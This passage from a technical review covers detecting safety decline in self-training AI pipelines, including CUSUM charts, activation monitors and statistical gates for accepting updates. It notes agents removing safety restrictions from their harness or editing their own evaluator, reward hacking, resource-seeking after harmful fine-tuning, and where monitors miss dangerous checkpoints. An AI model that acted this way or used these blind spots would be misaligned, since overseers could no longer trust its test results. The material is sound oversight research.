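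The fourth-power law combines two simpler results. Let *s* be the distance that training has moved the weights in the sensitive directions, scaled by how sensitive they are. The initial push in those directions is close to zero, but the turning acts like a constant acceleration γ, so after training time *t*

*s* ≈ ½γ*t*².

The starting model is assumed to be at its safest point, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl, so the loss grows with the square of the distance:

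loss ≈ ½*s*² ≈ γ²*t*⁴ / 8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 2⁴, or 16. The loss is the average fall in the log-probability of safe answers. If it is 0.01 after 10 steps, a typical safe answer is about 1% less probable than before training. After 20 steps, the loss is 0.16 and the answer is 15% less probable. After 40 steps, if the law still holds, the loss is 2.56 and the answer is 92% less probable. A tester who saw only the first result and expected a steady decline would have predicted a loss of 0.04 after 40 steps.

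If the first step already points partly in the sensitive directions, the distance along them grows in proportion to time. The loss grows with the square of time, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 4. This case is less misleading because the damage begins at once.

#### Gaps in the argument

The law gives a minimum loss only for an initial period of unspecified length. It also assumes infinitely small training steps on a fixed objective. In self-play the model keeps writing new problems, so the objective changes, and the direction of training could turn towards or away from the sensitive directions.

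The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that may grow as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ at short times. The fourth-power term is therefore sure to dominate only if the error term is very small, which the proof doesn't establish. This gap doesn't undermine the general idea that the path bends towards sensitive directions, but it makes the exact exponent less certain than the word "law" suggests.

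#### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues first checked the low-rank condition. They measured sensitivity on 100 safe answers, handling each block of weights separately because the full matrix is too large to compute. A few directions dominated in every block they examined.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and a judge model scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Training all of Qwen's weights on 100 harmless school mathematics problems raised its score from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.98 that openly harmful data produced. The same problems raised Llama's score only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, Llama's score stayed at about 1.1 after the mathematics problems, which is evidence against the claim that degradation is unavoidable.

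An "overlap score" measured how far each finished training run had moved the weights in the sensitive directions. When all the weights were trained, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the safe ones, but it missed one damaging set of ordinary instructions. It did not clearly work with LoRA. Springer and colleagues did not track safety over training time or measure the third condition, which they found required too much computation. The experiments therefore support the idea of sensitive directions but do not test the fourth-power curve.

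### Measured declines

Liu and colleagues recorded refusal rates that fell early and then levelled off, which is the opposite of an accelerating loss. The two findings can be reconciled, because a fourth-power phase might last only a few steps and end before the first test, and a refusal rate has to level off eventually since it can't fall below zero. But the curves then provide no evidence for the law.

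The curves published in *Your Agent May Misevolve* are smoothed averages of neighbouring results. Smoothing turns a sudden drop into a slope, so the 200-step decline they show is weaker evidence of gradual drift than it looks.

One experiment does show a delayed collapse in safety. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers. They tracked how far the model moved along "danger directions" in weight space, which they had found by training other copies of the model on harmful data. The weights moved fast at first, but the model's safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Then the movement slowed, and the score fell to below 1.0.

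In this case, the weights changed gradually but the behaviour changed suddenly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model tolerates moderate weight changes within a safe region and fails quickly once the weights leave it. Springer and colleagues instead propose that movement in the sensitive directions speeds up, although the two teams defined their directions differently. Because behaviour can change suddenly, a run of good test results may not show how close the model is to collapse.

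The test settings can also make a steady change look sudden. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers in each copy's training data. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less often each copy turned down extra resources or access than a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
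|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

With step-by-step reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until 90% of the data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a steady decline. These were separate training runs, not successive rounds, but a pipeline whose data slowly became worse could produce the same pattern. A gate that tested only with reasoning on would accept one candidate after another and then detect a sudden break, missing the gradual change that preceded it. Running the suite in both settings would reveal that change and wouldn't require access to the model's internals.

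### Detecting drift with a running sum

One comparison with the incumbent is enough to find a break, but detecting drift requires information from earlier rounds. The simplest source is a fixed reference version. *SafeAnchor* (2026), a method for training a model on one specialist field after another, tests the model on 200 harmful requests after each field and compares its refusal rate with the original model's. If the rate has fallen by more than a set fraction, the model gets 200 extra training steps with safety examples included. The extra training was triggered after 3 of 15 training stages.

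That check uses only the latest result. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, also uses the results in between, by adding up small excesses until they become too large to ignore. *SafeDream* (2026), which uses such a chart to detect attacks spread over a conversation, credits the method to Page in 1954. If *x*ₜ is the number of failures in round *t*, the running sum is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − expected failures − slack).

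The slack allows for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline. An alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold.

Suppose the original model fails on 4 of 400 harmful prompts on average, the slack is 2 and the alarm threshold is 5. Each round then adds its number of failures minus 6.

| Round | Failures in 400 | Failures minus 6 | Running sum |
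|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The alarm triggers in round four. Neighbouring rounds never differ by more than 2 failures, and the standard error of such a difference is between 3 and 4, so a gate that compared each candidate only with its predecessor would have found no significant change.

If the expected figure of 4 is reliable, 10 failures would be suspicious even without the chart, since chance produces that many in fewer than 1% of rounds. The running sum is more useful when a loss is small but lasting. Chance alone produces 7 or more failures in about one round in nine, so a single result of 7 means little. But if every round has 7 failures, the sum rises by 1 each round and triggers the alarm in round six.

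The chart also helps developers decide which version to restore. In the example, the sum was last at zero in round two, so the decline probably started around then. Rejecting the fourth candidate would leave the third in use, which may already be less safe than the original. The version from round two is a better choice, and developers should retest it before training resumes.

#### Choosing the threshold

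A lower threshold detects a loss sooner but gives more false alarms. In the example, if the true average stays at 4 failures, an alarm threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once in 400 rounds. If the average doubles to 8, the alarm sounds after 3.6 rounds on average. Lowering the threshold to 2 shortens that delay to 2.2 rounds but causes a false alarm about every 40 rounds. In a self-training pipeline, faulty versions generate training data until the loss is detected, which is a reason to accept more false alarms than in a factory.

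*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) lists a slack of half the standard deviation and a threshold of four standard deviations as common settings. With 4 expected failures, the standard deviation is about 2, so the slack is 1 and the threshold is 8. The sums in the example would then be 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the alarm would again sound in round four.

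*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes this kind of chart for models that change while in use, and cites a theorem to support it. Among all rules with the same average time between false alarms, a cumulative sum has the shortest worst-case average delay, at least when false alarms are rare. The exact result requires each round to add a log-likelihood ratio to the sum, which measures how much better the data fit a specified worse model than the original one. For a doubling from 4 failures to 8, this gives a slack of about 1.8, so the example is close to the ideal. But the theorem assumes a sudden, lasting change of known size, so the chart is a sensible but not optimal choice for detecting a slow decline.

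*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared cumulative-sum charts with a simple rule that repeats an ordinary check after each new batch of data. The simple rule gave many false alarms, while the charts kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%. Two other methods that correct for repeated testing were more reliable for judging whether quality had fallen by more than a tolerated amount, which is closer to what a gate with a non-inferiority margin tests.

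#### Keeping the chart valid

The expected number of failures has to come from a fixed version of the model. If testers reset it to the incumbent's latest result after each round, the expected number in the example would rise along with the failures, and the sum would stay at zero.

The expected number of failures must also match the prompts. Clinicians use "risk-adjusted" charts, which compare results with those expected for their mix of patients. A safety gate whose test prompts are renewed can do something similar by running the original model on the new prompts and using its number of failures as the expected number. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) suggests a second chart that tracks how often clinicians disagree with a judge model on cases they audit. In a safety gate, such a chart could show whether the judge has become less accurate. Without it, a decline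 in the judge's accuracy could be mistaken for a change in the model or could hide a real one.

Thresholds may not carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used cumulative sums to look for drift within long conversations. Settings chosen on GPT-4o-mini detected 6 of 18 cases of drift in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. Successive versions in a pipeline are more alike than these models, but the original settings may still need checking after many rounds. One way to check them is to test the same version repeatedly and measure how much its results vary.

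### Measuring change instead of harm

Safety tests need many prompts and a reliable judge, so several teams have looked for cheaper signals that a model has changed. The simplest is to count the requests that two versions handle differently. *RADE* (2026) defines this as the probability that a request leads to a different type of outcome, such as an answer instead of a refusal:

D = Pr[ outcome of version *t* ≠ outcome of version *t* + 1 ].

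Gained and lost refusals can cancel out in the refusal rate, but D counts both. People can also read the answers that changed. D doesn't show whether the candidate is worse, because some of the changes may be improvements. If both versions answered a request, D also misses any dangerous change in the answer.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four kinds of change into a Goal Drift Index:

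GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional.

The semantic part compares the meaning of the original and new answers, using numerical representations of the text. The lexical part compares their words, the structural part compares their length and layout, and the distributional part compares the spread of recent answers. The improvement process stops if the index exceeds a threshold, set at 0.44 in the experiments. Sahoo and colleagues always use the initial model as the baseline.

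The index is a poor guide to harm. A refusal that becomes twice as long counts as the maximum change in length, although it is just as safe. The semantic part ranges from 0 to 1, so even a complete reversal of meaning adds at most 0.38 to the index, which would stay below the threshold unless other parts also changed.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 improvement cycles per task. Average quality rose by 13%. In each cycle, Qwen3-8B received an "improvement prompt" that included feedback on the last answer. They describe the result as an improved model but don't report training its weights, so the experiment seems to show a model revising its answers and provides little evidence about drift in self-training.

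The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The paper presents this as evidence that the safeguards worked, but the study had no comparison run without them. The truthfulness tasks produced 170 rule violations, including 91 fabrications, yet their average index was only 0.354. The calibration also uses little data. The weights and threshold come from 18 tasks with three cycles each, or from six tasks according to another passage. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5%, 91.5% and 91.0% in different places. The count of 173 out of 189 supports 91.5%, but a chart description gives 72.5% as the share that did not converge, which matches the 27.5% figure.

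### Reading the model's activations

A more direct approach is to track a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this to look for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

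The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions to show it and instructions to do the opposite. They used the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the direction for that trait. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model then used the seven measurements to predict how often the trained model would give misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6%.

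On three datasets not used to set up the monitor, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and gave 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones (2.0%). A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The tests covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

To test whether the monitor was merely detecting that a model had been trained, Nghiem and colleagues took an existing dataset of dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write safe answers to the same questions. They trained separate copies of each model on the two sets. The safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet models trained on safe answers gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for models trained on dangerous ones. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged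 0.9% of the safe ones. The pattern of change across the seven traits was therefore a better sign of dangerous training than the total amount of change.

The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before misaligned answers passed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that it can reduce the amount of full safety testing by showing which checkpoints need it.

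The monitor also depended on conditions that a self-improvement pipeline may not meet. The main results used LoRA, and the activations shifted over about 60 steps. When all the weights were trained, most of the shift occurred within 10 steps and the monitor missed over 21% of dangerous checkpoints. It also failed when training started from a model that was already misaligned, even after recalibration. A pipeline that continues from its latest weights could be training such a model after several rounds of drift. Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which self-play systems such as Absolute Zero use.

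Kaplan used the same code on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B and called the readings "sensitive but not specific". Training Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading, and replacing that advice with harmful advice added a further shift about half as large. The model trained on correct advice did not seek more resources or access in its answers. A large reading after harmless training is therefore a reason to run more tests, but is not enough to reject a candidate.

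In an exploratory comparison, however, models refused fewer harmful requests after training on correct advice. The refusal rate fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off. Comparing a model trained on harmful data with one trained on harmless data isolates the effect of the harmful content, but it hides the loss of refusals that harmless data can cause. That loss is the main concern when a model trains on its own mathematics and code, so a gate also has to compare the candidate with the model from before any of this training.

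## The statistics of accepting one update after another

Many self-improvement loops use a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. Chance can decide any one comparison, and the loop makes a new one every round. Suppose the incumbent and all the candidates have a true refusal rate of 98% on harmful requests, and testers give each version 400 new prompts per round. The candidate will score higher about 45% of the time, so over 40 rounds the gate will accept about 18 candidates that are no safer. If a candidate's true refusal rate is one percentage point lower than the incumbent's, the gate will still accept it about one time in seven.

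A significance test makes such errors rarer, but they still accumulate over repeated tests. A test with a 5% error rate accepts, on average, one in 20 of the candidates it should reject. Over 40 independent tests of such candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A false acceptance means accepting a candidate that is worse than the gate allows. Most published gates of this kind require an improvement, so for them accepting a candidate that is only as good as the incumbent is also an error.

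*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often a greedy gate accepts revisions that don't help. Small Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems while a separate model proposed revisions to their instructions, and the gate checked every revision on the same 40 problems. In one experiment, where no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 revisions per run. When tested on 120 fresh problems, between 72% and 100% of those revisions were not improvements. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy on average, while the largest lost none.

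### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

Testers can remove some of the noise by giving both versions the same prompts and looking only at those on which the versions differ. *SafeEvolve* (2026) does this for an agent's harness. It changes one component at a time and runs the old and new harness on the same tasks, so that testers can trace any difference to that change.

An e-process turns these differences into a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often testers look at it. For each prompt, let X be 1 if only the candidate behaves safely, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they do equally well. The evidence E starts at 1, and each prompt multiplies it by 1 + λX:

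E = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ).

Testers choose λ, a number between 0 and 1, before they see the result. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted error rate. For an error rate of 5%, this threshold is 20. If E doesn't reach the threshold before the prompts run out, the incumbent stays.

With λ = 0.5, the value that ZayxShawn used, each win for the candidate multiplies E by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Here is a run in which the candidate wins ten of eleven disagreements:

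| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for candidate | win | win | loss | win | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| E | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

The gate accepts at the eleventh disagreement. Without the loss, eight wins would have been enough.

The method works like a bet. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 dollar has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, X is zero or negative on average, so E doesn't grow on average and the same limit applies to it. This limit, called Ville's inequality, lets testers check E after every prompt and stop early, which saves computing time.

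An ordinary test's error rate holds only if testers fix the number of prompts beforehand and look at the results once. The *SAGE* gate, by Wang and colleagues, uses an ordinary test. With wins and losses weighted equally, eight wins and no losses pass, while five wins and three losses do not.

When λ is 0.5, a win followed by a loss leaves E at 75% of its earlier value, so E tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. With a smaller λ, the test can detect a smaller advantage, but it needs more prompts when the advantage is large.

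### A limit for each candidate

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, starts a new e-process for each candidate and limits the chance of accepting a worthless one to 5%. This limit applies to each candidate separately, with no guarantee for the run as a whole. With 40 worthless candidates, PACE could accept two on average.

In a second experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the proposing model could delete for a large gain. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the greedy gate accepted 3.4 changes per run, 42% of which were not improvements. PACE accepted only the one correct change per run and used about 18% fewer test problems. Both gates ended with the same accuracy. When the planted instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy gate 18, because PACE sometimes lacked the evidence to accept a real improvement.

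ZayxShawn argues that a correction across rounds is unnecessary, partly because a variant that used one missed the real improvement at a strict setting. Simulations by Wu and colleagues give this some support. A gate with a 5% error limit per candidate made at least one false acceptance in only 3–4% of 40-round runs, far below 87%. But the rate was that low because a quick preliminary check had already removed most of the worthless candidates and each remaining test erred only about 1% of the time, and neither condition is guaranteed in other pipelines.

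### A limit for the whole run

Statistical Gödel Machines, the gates that Wu and colleagues propose, limit the chance of even one false acceptance in the entire run. They do this with an error budget, a total risk that the gate divides among its tests. If αₖ is the error rate allowed in attempt *k* and δ is the budget, the chance of any false acceptance is at most

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The proof needs little more than this addition. The attempts need not be independent, and a candidate may depend on everything that happened earlier, as long as each test is valid given that history. Failed attempts also use up the budget.

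When nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the gate can use

αₖ = 0.05 / [*k*(*k* + 1)].

These rates never add up to more than 0.05, however long the run lasts. The first attempt gets 0.025, so E must reach 40. E must reach 120 on the second attempt and 2,200 on the tenth. A team that plans 40 attempts could instead give each one 0.05/40, which requires E to reach 800 every time.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in which a program changed its own settings for numerical integration. A nearly greedy gate accepted any candidate that did better on a sample of eight problems. In 76.5% of its runs, it accepted at least one update that did not improve the program, and in each of those runs at least one accepted update made it worse. The gate with the error budget made no false acceptances. Its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the nearly greedy gate,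 and it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons.

These results depend heavily on the task. When the program had to meet a stricter accuracy requirement, neither gate made an error and both reached the same success rate, so the extra testing did not help. A gate with a 5% limit per candidate also did as well as the one with a whole-run limit, and needed less testing. The experiment is good evidence against the greedy gate, but not for preferring a whole-run limit to a limit per candidate.

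A short test with an image classifier shows how the gate works on trained weights. The first candidate scored 11.9 points higher than the incumbent in 25,000 comparisons, and the gate accepted it. Training continued from that version, and the next candidate scored 0.4 points higher on the development images. In 25,000 new comparisons it won 401, lost 405 and tied the rest, so the gate kept the incumbent.

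*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for agents that revise their own harness. Their gate calculates a guaranteed minimum gain before accepting each update. With high probability, the total gain over the run is at least the sum of those minimums. The guarantee is for the average reward over all user tasks, so performance on some tasks can still get worse.

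### A limit on the share of bad updates

Gao and colleagues designed their gate, called TRUST, to be less strict. If R is the number of updates accepted during a run and F is the number of those that lose at least the margin, TRUST limits

expected value of F / max(R, 1) ≤ *q*.

This quantity is called the false evolution rate. If every candidate is bad, a single acceptance makes the share of accepted updates that are bad 100%, so the limit is as strict as a whole-run limit of the same size. If many good updates are accepted, the limit allows some bad ones. For example, a 5% limit allows one bad update alongside 19 good ones.

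The error rate for round *t* depends on how many updates the gate has already accepted:

αₜ = (share of remaining budget) × (remaining budget) × (updates accepted so far + 1).

The round then uses up αₜ/(updates accepted so far + 1) of the total allowance, *q*. A false acceptance has a probability of at most αₜ and adds at most 1/(updates accepted so far + 1) to the final share of bad updates. The amount used is therefore at least as large as the expected increase in that share, and the amounts for all rounds can't add up to more than *q*.

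Suppose a budget of 0.30 is divided evenly over 30 rounds. The first round has an error rate of 0.01, so E must reach 100. After five accepted updates, the error rate is 0.06 and E needs to reach only about 17. TRUST becomes less demanding as it accepts updates, whereas the budget in the Gödel machine makes each attempt harder than the last. TRUST also lets a language model shift budget towards promising candidates, and a bad guess can waste budget but can't break the limit.

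Gao and colleagues compared several gates on agents that revised their own harness for question answering and programming. They ran each of the six combinations of task and model five times, with 30 rounds per run. The table shows averages over the six combinations.

| Gate | Final gain, in points | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% |
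| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Gödel machine (Hoeffding test) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% |

TRUST cut the share of inferior updates from 45.59% to 2.78%. PACE had an even lower share, but TRUST accepted more of the real improvements. The Gödel machine accepted three updates in all 30 runs, and a version with a different test accepted none. The greedy gate accepted about half of the real improvements. It gained quickly at first but later lost some of that gain, and TRUST overtook it.

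Gao and colleagues measured a low share of bad updates, but their guarantee was much weaker. They limited the share to 30% on average over many runs, and they counted an update as bad only if it lost at least 10 points. The published averages and standard errors imply that all the errors came from two of the 30 runs. Half the accepted updates in one of those runs were no improvement, as were a third in the other.

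### What the evidence costs

A stricter error rate requires more evidence, but the number of wins needed rises slowly because each win multiplies E. With λ = 0.5, eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, and 19 are enough to reach the 2,200 required at the tenth attempt. The fortieth attempt requires 32,800, which takes 26 wins in a row.

Small improvements are the expensive ones. Wu and colleagues give a number of paired observations that is always enough for a test of fixed size. If the true gain is μ and the acceptable chance of missing it is β, that number is

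n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

The formula gives about 82,000 paired observations for an 80% chance of accepting a candidate with a gain of 2 percentage points at the tenth attempt. At a plain 5% error rate it gives about 45,000, so the shrinking error budget accounts for less than half of the total.

The rest comes mostly from the formula's assumption that the results are as noisy as possible. If the two versions differ on only 10% of the prompts, a standard approximation gives a requirement of about 4,300 prompts. That is still ten times the size of HarmBench, and it covers only one decision on one measure.

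A gate that tests too few prompts misses real improvements. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, the gate could use at most 512 observations per candidate. A candidate with a moderate gain that reached this stage had a 28.7% chance of passing at an error rate of 5%, and a 4.6% chance at the tenth attempt. No other test with the same error rate and number of observations could have raised the chance at the tenth attempt above 14.6%. In the two simulated settings where most gains were of this size or smaller, the gate accepted 0.3 improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for a gate with a 5% limit per candidate.

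Hamm and Zhang found the same trade-off when they simulated gates that accepted an edit only if it was almost certain to be an improvement. None of the 608,743 accepted edits lowered the true average score. But with 100 test items per category, the gate accepted only one edit across 18,000 runs. With 20,000 items per category and moderate conflict between categories, a gate that also guarded against drops below each category's starting score achieved 86% of the improvement possible with perfect measurement.

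A much less demanding rule may be enough to prevent noticeable falls in score. Hamm and Zhang started a small Qwen model from an already good prompt and let it propose 100 revisions per run. When revisions could be accepted without a minimum gain, 54 of the 120 accepted across ten runs brought no improvement, and the average score fell noticeably at some point in seven runs. Requiring a gain of one standard error prevented such falls in all ten runs without measurably lowering the final score. This rule gives no guarantee for the whole run, and ten runs are too few to rule out occasional failures.

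Whether a strict gate helps also depends on how good the proposals are. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found that greedy gates did the most harm when the test set was very small, and that the advantage of a statistical gate shrank by about 90% as the set grew from 16 to 128 examples. With 16 examples, strict tests rejected nearly everything. That was the best policy on a task where few proposals helped, but it sacrificed gains on a task where many did. In complete runs, one statistical gate ended 6.2 points below the greedy gate on a question-sorting task.

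Gating updates also takes time. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a coding agent whose design includes a gate based on the Gödel machine's error budget. Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so the reported gains of four and five solved problems out of 52 are not evidence that it works.

### Testing for safety instead of improvement

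The experiments with PACE, the Gödel machine and TRUST all used task scores. A safety gate can use the same mathematics, but it usually needs a different starting assumption. Wu and colleagues assume the candidate is no better and accept it only when the evidence contradicts this. That assumption is a poor fit for a safety score near 100%, which leaves little room for improvement.

The gate by Cai and colleagues requires a gain on the tasks the agent fails and limits the average change on the tasks it handles well. Suppose an agent behaves unsafely in 2% of cases and the gate allows a 2-point change in the rest. The change could lower the overall score by 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 points, while fixing every failure would raise it by only 2 points. The gate could therefore certify an overall improvement only if the candidate fixed almost every failure and the measurement error was below 0.04 points.

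For safety, the gate should start from the non-inferiority assumption, that the candidate is worse than the margin allows, so weak evidence blocks the update. For a margin *m*, the formula that Gao and colleagues use becomes, before any correction for reused prompts,

multiply E by 1 + λ(X + *m*)/(1 − *m*).

Equal results now count slightly in the candidate's favour, because they are evidence against a loss. With a 1-point margin and λ = 0.5, each prompt on which the versions do equally well multiplies E by about 1.005, and each lost refusal halves it. After 200 equal results, E is 2.7, so the gate keeps the incumbent. It takes 595 equal results for E to reach 20, the threshold for accepting the candidate, and each lost refusal adds about 138 to that number. With a shrinking budget, the tenth attempt in a run requires 1,528 equal results even if no refusals are lost.

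Real versions rarely agree so closely. If both versions refuse 98% of requests and their failures are independent, E tends to shrink at λ = 0.5 even though the candidate is just as safe. With λ near 0.25, E grows and reaches 20 after roughly 2,400 prompts.

A shrinking error budget would be hazardous in a "no detected harm" gate because it would make the gate more permissive in every round. By the tenth attempt, the gate would let a candidate through unless the evidence of harm reached 2,200 to 1.

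Some of the reported benefits also matter less for safety. In the simulations where the Gödel machine made fewer false acceptances than a gate with a limit per candidate, at least 98.7% of the reduction came from runs whose only errors were accepting updates with no effect. A safety gate can accept updates that leave safety unchanged. It must still guard against losses that are each within the margin but add up over many updates, so the choice of reference version matters even with perfect error control.

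#### Several safety measures at once

A safety gate normally has several measures, such as weapons requests, privacy and damage by agents. If the candidate must pass a separate test on each, the error rate doesn't rise with the number of tests. A candidate that is unacceptable on privacy must still pass the privacy test, and the chance of that is at most 5% regardless of its other results.

A good candidate needs about a 98% chance of passing each of ten independent tests to have an 80% chance of passing them all. For versions that refuse 98% of requests and a 1-point margin, raising the chance of passing each test from 80% to 98% increases the number of prompts needed per version from about 2,400 to about 5,200. At the tenth attempt under the shrinking error budget, each version needs about 11,000 prompts.

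The loop in *Enmo Safety* is one of the few that use safety scores to decide whether to accept an update. It tests both unsafe behaviour and refusals of harmless prompts. But a rule like this is still greedy if it compares the raw rates, and with few prompts it will make the same errors as any other greedy rule.

#### Which limit suits safety

A limit on the share of bad updates is hard to defend for severe harms. If 19 updates make the model slightly better at refusing to write insults and one makes it willing to help with a nerve agent, only 5% of the updates are bad. Splitting one good update into several small ones could lower that share further.

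A whole-run limit suits such harms better, but it may stop the pipeline. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, including a limit on how much evidence each test can provide, a gate with a fixed total budget will accept only finitely many updates, even if the candidates keep improving. They don't show when the last acceptance will come. A practical compromise is to use a whole-run limit with large test sets for a few severe harms, and a per-candidate limit for everything else.

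### Does error control keep the loop safe?

These guarantees are theorems, so they hold whenever their conditions do. For a self-training pipeline, the important conditions are that the score measures safety, that the test uses fresh samples or corrects for reuse, that the candidate can't change the evaluator, and that the objective stays fixed.

The score is the weakest point. Hamm and Zhang state that behaviour outside the measured categories is unprotected, and that an edit can remove one of several overlapping safeguards without changing any score, because the others still catch the tested failures. Even perfect error control would not have stopped the R-Zero models described earlier unless the gate had also tested for reward hacking.

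A biased judge weakens the guarantee too. If the judge's scores can be wrong by up to *b* points, Hamm and Zhang's limit on the loss grows by 2*b*. A possible bias of 3 points turns a 1-point margin into a 7-point one, before any sampling error. Adding prompts reduces the sampling error but not the bias. An average is also a poor measure of rare disasters, and Wu and colleagues say that their theorem does not limit them.

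Fresh samples are easier to arrange, but few pipelines have enough. Gao and colleagues drew every test from the same 200 examples and made the threshold stricter for examples that the gate had used before. On one task, 23% of accepted updates brought no improvement when the gate applied no correction, compared with 10% under the standard correction and none under a correction three times as large. The guarantee holds only if the correction is at least as large as the bias from reuse, which they have no way to measure.

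Hamm and Zhang measured such a bias. With ten reused test items per category, a greedy gate overstated the total gain by 6.8 points when the model that wrote the revisions had access to the items, and by 4.6 points when it didn't, since choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. With 40 items per category, the bias was about 1 point. Wu and colleagues show that drawing new random samples from a fixed pool avoids the problem mathematically, but the result then applies only to that pool. A model that has learned the pool's prompts could pass a valid test and still be less safe on other prompts.

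The evaluator needs protection because a loop that can edit code may edit its own test. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its harness or get answers without doing the task, and keeps all safeguards in parts the agent can't modify. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows changes to the local evaluator only when its results diverge from the real-world evaluator's. Such a change may make the test more accurate, but an error budget calculated for the old evaluator no longer covers the new one.

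A fixed objective is difficult to combine with good safety testing. S(*v*) is the share of situations in which a version behaves safely, so its meaning changes when testers add new attacks to those situations. Earlier acceptances provide no evidence about the new attacks. If the team also starts a new 5% budget with each renewal, ten renewals could raise the chance of at least one false acceptance to about 40%. Dividing one budget among all the renewals avoids this but requires stricter tests.

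The update itself can also change the situations the agent faces. A more capable agent receives different tasks and takes different actions, so the old test cases may no longer represent its use. Sengupta subtracts an allowance for this from the measured gain, but the allowance depends on knowing how much an update changes those situations. Sengupta says that nobody has proved the combined method safe. A certificate also covers only the weights the testers examined. Training again with the same method and different random choices produces a new candidate, which needs its own test.

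## What carries over from continuous integration in software

Programmers had to manage frequent updates long before AI developers did, and their standard method is continuous integration. Each programmer submits small changes to a shared copy of the code at least once a day. For each change, the system builds the program and runs a fixed suite of tests on it. If a test fails, the system keeps the change out of the shared copy.

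The guide *Continuous Integration* gives three criteria for whether a team practices continuous integration: all engineers add their code to the shared copy daily, every change triggers the tests, and the team usually fixes a broken build within ten minutes. A self-improvement pipeline can meet the first two, with a training run in place of the programmer's change. The third is harder because nobody can repair a model's weights in ten minutes, so the practical response to a failed test is to reject the candidate model.

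### A code change and a weight update

A reviewer can read the lines in a code change, and software tools can trace which other parts of the program use them. A weight update may alter billions of numbers that no reviewer can interpret. Gong and colleagues note that the effects of an update can reach well beyond the tasks or examples that caused it.

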